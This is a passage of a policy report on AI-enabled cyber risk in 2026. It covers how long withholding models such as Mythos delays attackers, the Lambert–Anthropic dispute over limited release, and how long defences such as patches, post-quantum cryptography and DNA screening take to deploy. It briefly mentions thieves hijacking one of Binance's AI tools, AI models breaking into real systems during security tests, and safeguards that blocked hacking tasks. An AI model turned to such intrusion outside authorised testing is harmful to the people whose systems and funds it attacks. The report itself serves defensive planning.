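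Word leaked before the fixes were ready. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026). The timing rule calls for stopgaps like these, because the sites lost some service for a few days but did not have to rely on installing a fix before attackers arrived. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, though SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no sign of wider damage by then. Website owners therefore had no more than five days between the fix and the first known successful attack.

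In May, Britain's NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates (OECD, *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation*, 2026). That gave them almost four months to prepare before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. On 3 November the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, and said that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. But officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

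The NCSC issued a stronger warning on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which had no planted flaws. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advises connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

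If AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag in hacking applies to whatever solved Zero Energy, criminals will have an equivalent between April and July 2027. Organisations that need nine months to write and install fixes would then be two to five months late, even if they started on the day Zero Energy was solved. A large advance may take longer to copy, as GPT-4 did, but relying on that would be unwise.

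### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the delay prevented much harm. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that anything had changed. Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, there would have been more attacks and the danger would have grown faster, but it would not have changed in kind and the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert was answering people who had predicted much worse, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands.

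After the October disclosures, Lambert qualified the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert largely stands by the earlier argument but says "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also admits to being nervous about the prediction and to not being a security expert. On the Firefox experiment, Lambert argues that a working exploit is only one step in a crime, since the attacker must still bring victims to the page and profit from what is stolen.

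Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic disagree, arguing that limited release let trusted defenders find thousands of flaws before criminals had a comparable model. AISI's point that a developer can still act against misuse of a closed model supports part of this argument, because it means that a gap of several months has some value even if nobody fixes any software.

Lambert's evidence concerns GLM-5.3 in September, after defenders had been working for five months. It cannot show what would have happened in April without that work. But Anthropic's own figures make it hard to attribute the calm entirely to that work. Maintainers had fixed only a few hundred open-source flaws by early September, so if that software was in great danger in April, most of the danger remained when GLM-5.3 arrived. Partners' private fixes may explain the calm, but nobody outside the companies can check.

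Other facts often cited in this dispute do little to settle it. By November, attackers had used only 2 of the 442 reported flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring about those flaws, but reporting a flaw is supposed to prevent attacks on it, and criminals with their own models would find different flaws. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and the investigation found that they had hijacked one of its AI tools. But the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps in the theft needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026).

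Researchers could come much closer to an answer by giving GLM-5.3 the same budget to attack two versions of the same programs, one from early April and one from late August. If it broke into the April versions far more often, the delay removed opportunities for attackers. If it did about equally well against both, the head start achieved little, at least for those programs. Ament and colleagues' results for Firefox point slightly towards the second outcome, since the model successfully attacked every version they tested, months after Mozilla's large batch of fixes. But those attacks used newly published fixes, so they don't measure how many old flaws remained.

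Records of real attacks would also help show whether the head start mattered. If it did, attacks on previously unknown flaws should have risen less after August in products whose makers had early access to Mythos than in similar products whose makers did not. Investigators would also need to establish how often attackers had used an open-weight model. Companies can take months to discover a break-in, so a fair count for the autumn of 2026 will not exist before the middle of 2027. Lambert has been right so far that no collapse followed the release of GLM-5.3, but it is still unknown what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April.

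### Defences that take years

Software fixes are quick compared with most other defences:

| Defence | Building | Deploying | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser update | Days to weeks | About a week | The release schedule |
| Fix to an open-source component | Weeks to months | Months to years | Volunteers' time, then every product that contains it |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Nearly 8 years for the first standards | 10 years in the British plan | Finding and replacing old systems |
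| Update to DNA screening | About 10 months | Not known | Suppliers that do not screen |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months | More than a year | Factories and distribution |
| Respirators | None, since they exist | Months, if bought early | Lack of money between emergencies |

*Post-quantum cryptography* is encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The American standards agency NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. In 2025, Britain's NCSC set out a timetable for organisations to switch. By 2028 they should know what they need to replace, by 2031 they should have moved their most important systems, and by 2035 they should have finished.

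That timetable assumed the threat was a future quantum computer, but the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect cryptography in use now. Both companies have brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). If the withheld methods stay secret for a year, an organisation following the 2025 timetable would not have finished its inventory when they came out. How much that matters depends on which algorithms are weak and how weak they are.

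Encryption also has to be ready earlier than the timing rule suggests, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses this as an inequality. An organisation is already too late if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long its data must stay secret, *y* is how long the move will take, and *z* is the time until somebody can break the old method. A hospital that has to protect records for 20 years and needs 5 to change its systems should start 25 years before the break. Digital signatures are more forgiving, since a recorded signature is of little use to a forger until the method fails, but a device with a signing key built into its hardware may be impossible to update.

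Some of this work is already finished. Since 2024, Chrome has by default used a post-quantum method to agree keys with websites, and most users never noticed the change. As with Firefox's fixes, the move was fast where one company controlled the software on both sides or could update it automatically.

DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking the customer. This defence needs updating as AI improves. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. They worked confidentially with the software's makers for about ten months on an improvement, which caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. They made this improvement before publishing the problem, as a careful researcher would with a software flaw.

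Coverage is the weaker point, because many large suppliers screen voluntarily but a buyer needs to find only one that does not. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal money to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for that policy to be revised or replaced. Passing a law that applied to every supplier would take longer than any AI lag measured so far, which is a reason to start before a particular model crosses a threshold.

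Vaccines take the longest of these biological defences to deliver. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. A year later, about half of the world's people were fully vaccinated, but fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose. The eleven months from sequence to authorisation depended on earlier work, because researchers had spent years studying the vaccine method and related coronaviruses before anybody knew which disease they would need the method for.

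Respirators, which filter the air a person breathes, work against almost any airborne disease, so a government can buy them before it knows the threat, but keeping them in stock is harder. The United States distributed about 85 million from its national stockpile in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them by 2020. Because a finished defence can stop being ready for use, the schedule needs a date for checking it again.

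A five-month lag is too short to help much with these defences by itself. A government that starts developing a vaccine on the day a dangerous model appears will finish after the model has spread. But it can use the extra months to complete work already under way, such as a large order of respirators or an update to screening software.

### The order of work

For each defence, the planner takes the date on which the restriction will probably fail and subtracts the time needed to build and deploy the defence. The result is the latest safe date to start work. The defences with the earliest start dates come first, even if others are more urgent in other ways. In the industrial example, the manufacturers should begin with the controllers that take longest to update, since a fix that takes one week to install can wait.

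Defences that should already have been started need a stopgap on the first day. The simplest is to take systems off the public internet if they do not need to be there. Requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good activity records also help, because neither depends on a particular fix arriving in time. These measures work against AI as well as people. During security tests in the summer of 2026, several companies' models got into real systems, and Martin reports that most used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

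The fixes come next, starting with widely used software that is open to the internet. Whoever writes a fix should keep it private until it is ready to ship, then install it everywhere at once, as far as possible. To help more defenders take part, Anthropic has since October let verified security teams apply for three levels of access to its models with fewer safeguards. In a test reported by The Hacker News, the most cautious level still blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks, so a team that needs to test its systems by attacking them must qualify for a higher level.

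The plan should also assume that some attacks will succeed. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more expensive to attempt, defence stops an attempt from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the harm that follows. For an attack on a power grid, remedy means spare equipment, a rehearsed repair plan and compensation for those affected. Remedy is often the only one of the three that an operator can improve without waiting for a software supplier. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that governments should plan for a world in which everybody has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and put less effort into keeping such models from people.

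Several measurements can show early that the schedule is slipping:

- **Reports arrive faster than fixes.** Glasswing's open-source reports outran fixes by about seven to one from May to November, which was already visible in the first month's figures.
- **Installation is not getting faster.** The useful number is how many days pass before 90 per cent of users have a fix. A count of fixes written can rise while this stays the same.
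- **Attackers need less time than the release cycle.** Firefox's weekly updates were too slow once a model could build an attack in two days.
- **A rival catches up early.** If a comparable closed model appears in the first weeks, as GPT-5.5 did after 16 days, the planner should shorten the assumed lag at once.
- **Stopgaps become permanent.** A hospital that disconnected a system for a month and still has it disconnected after six has probably stopped working on the fix, and staff will eventually reconnect the system because they need it.
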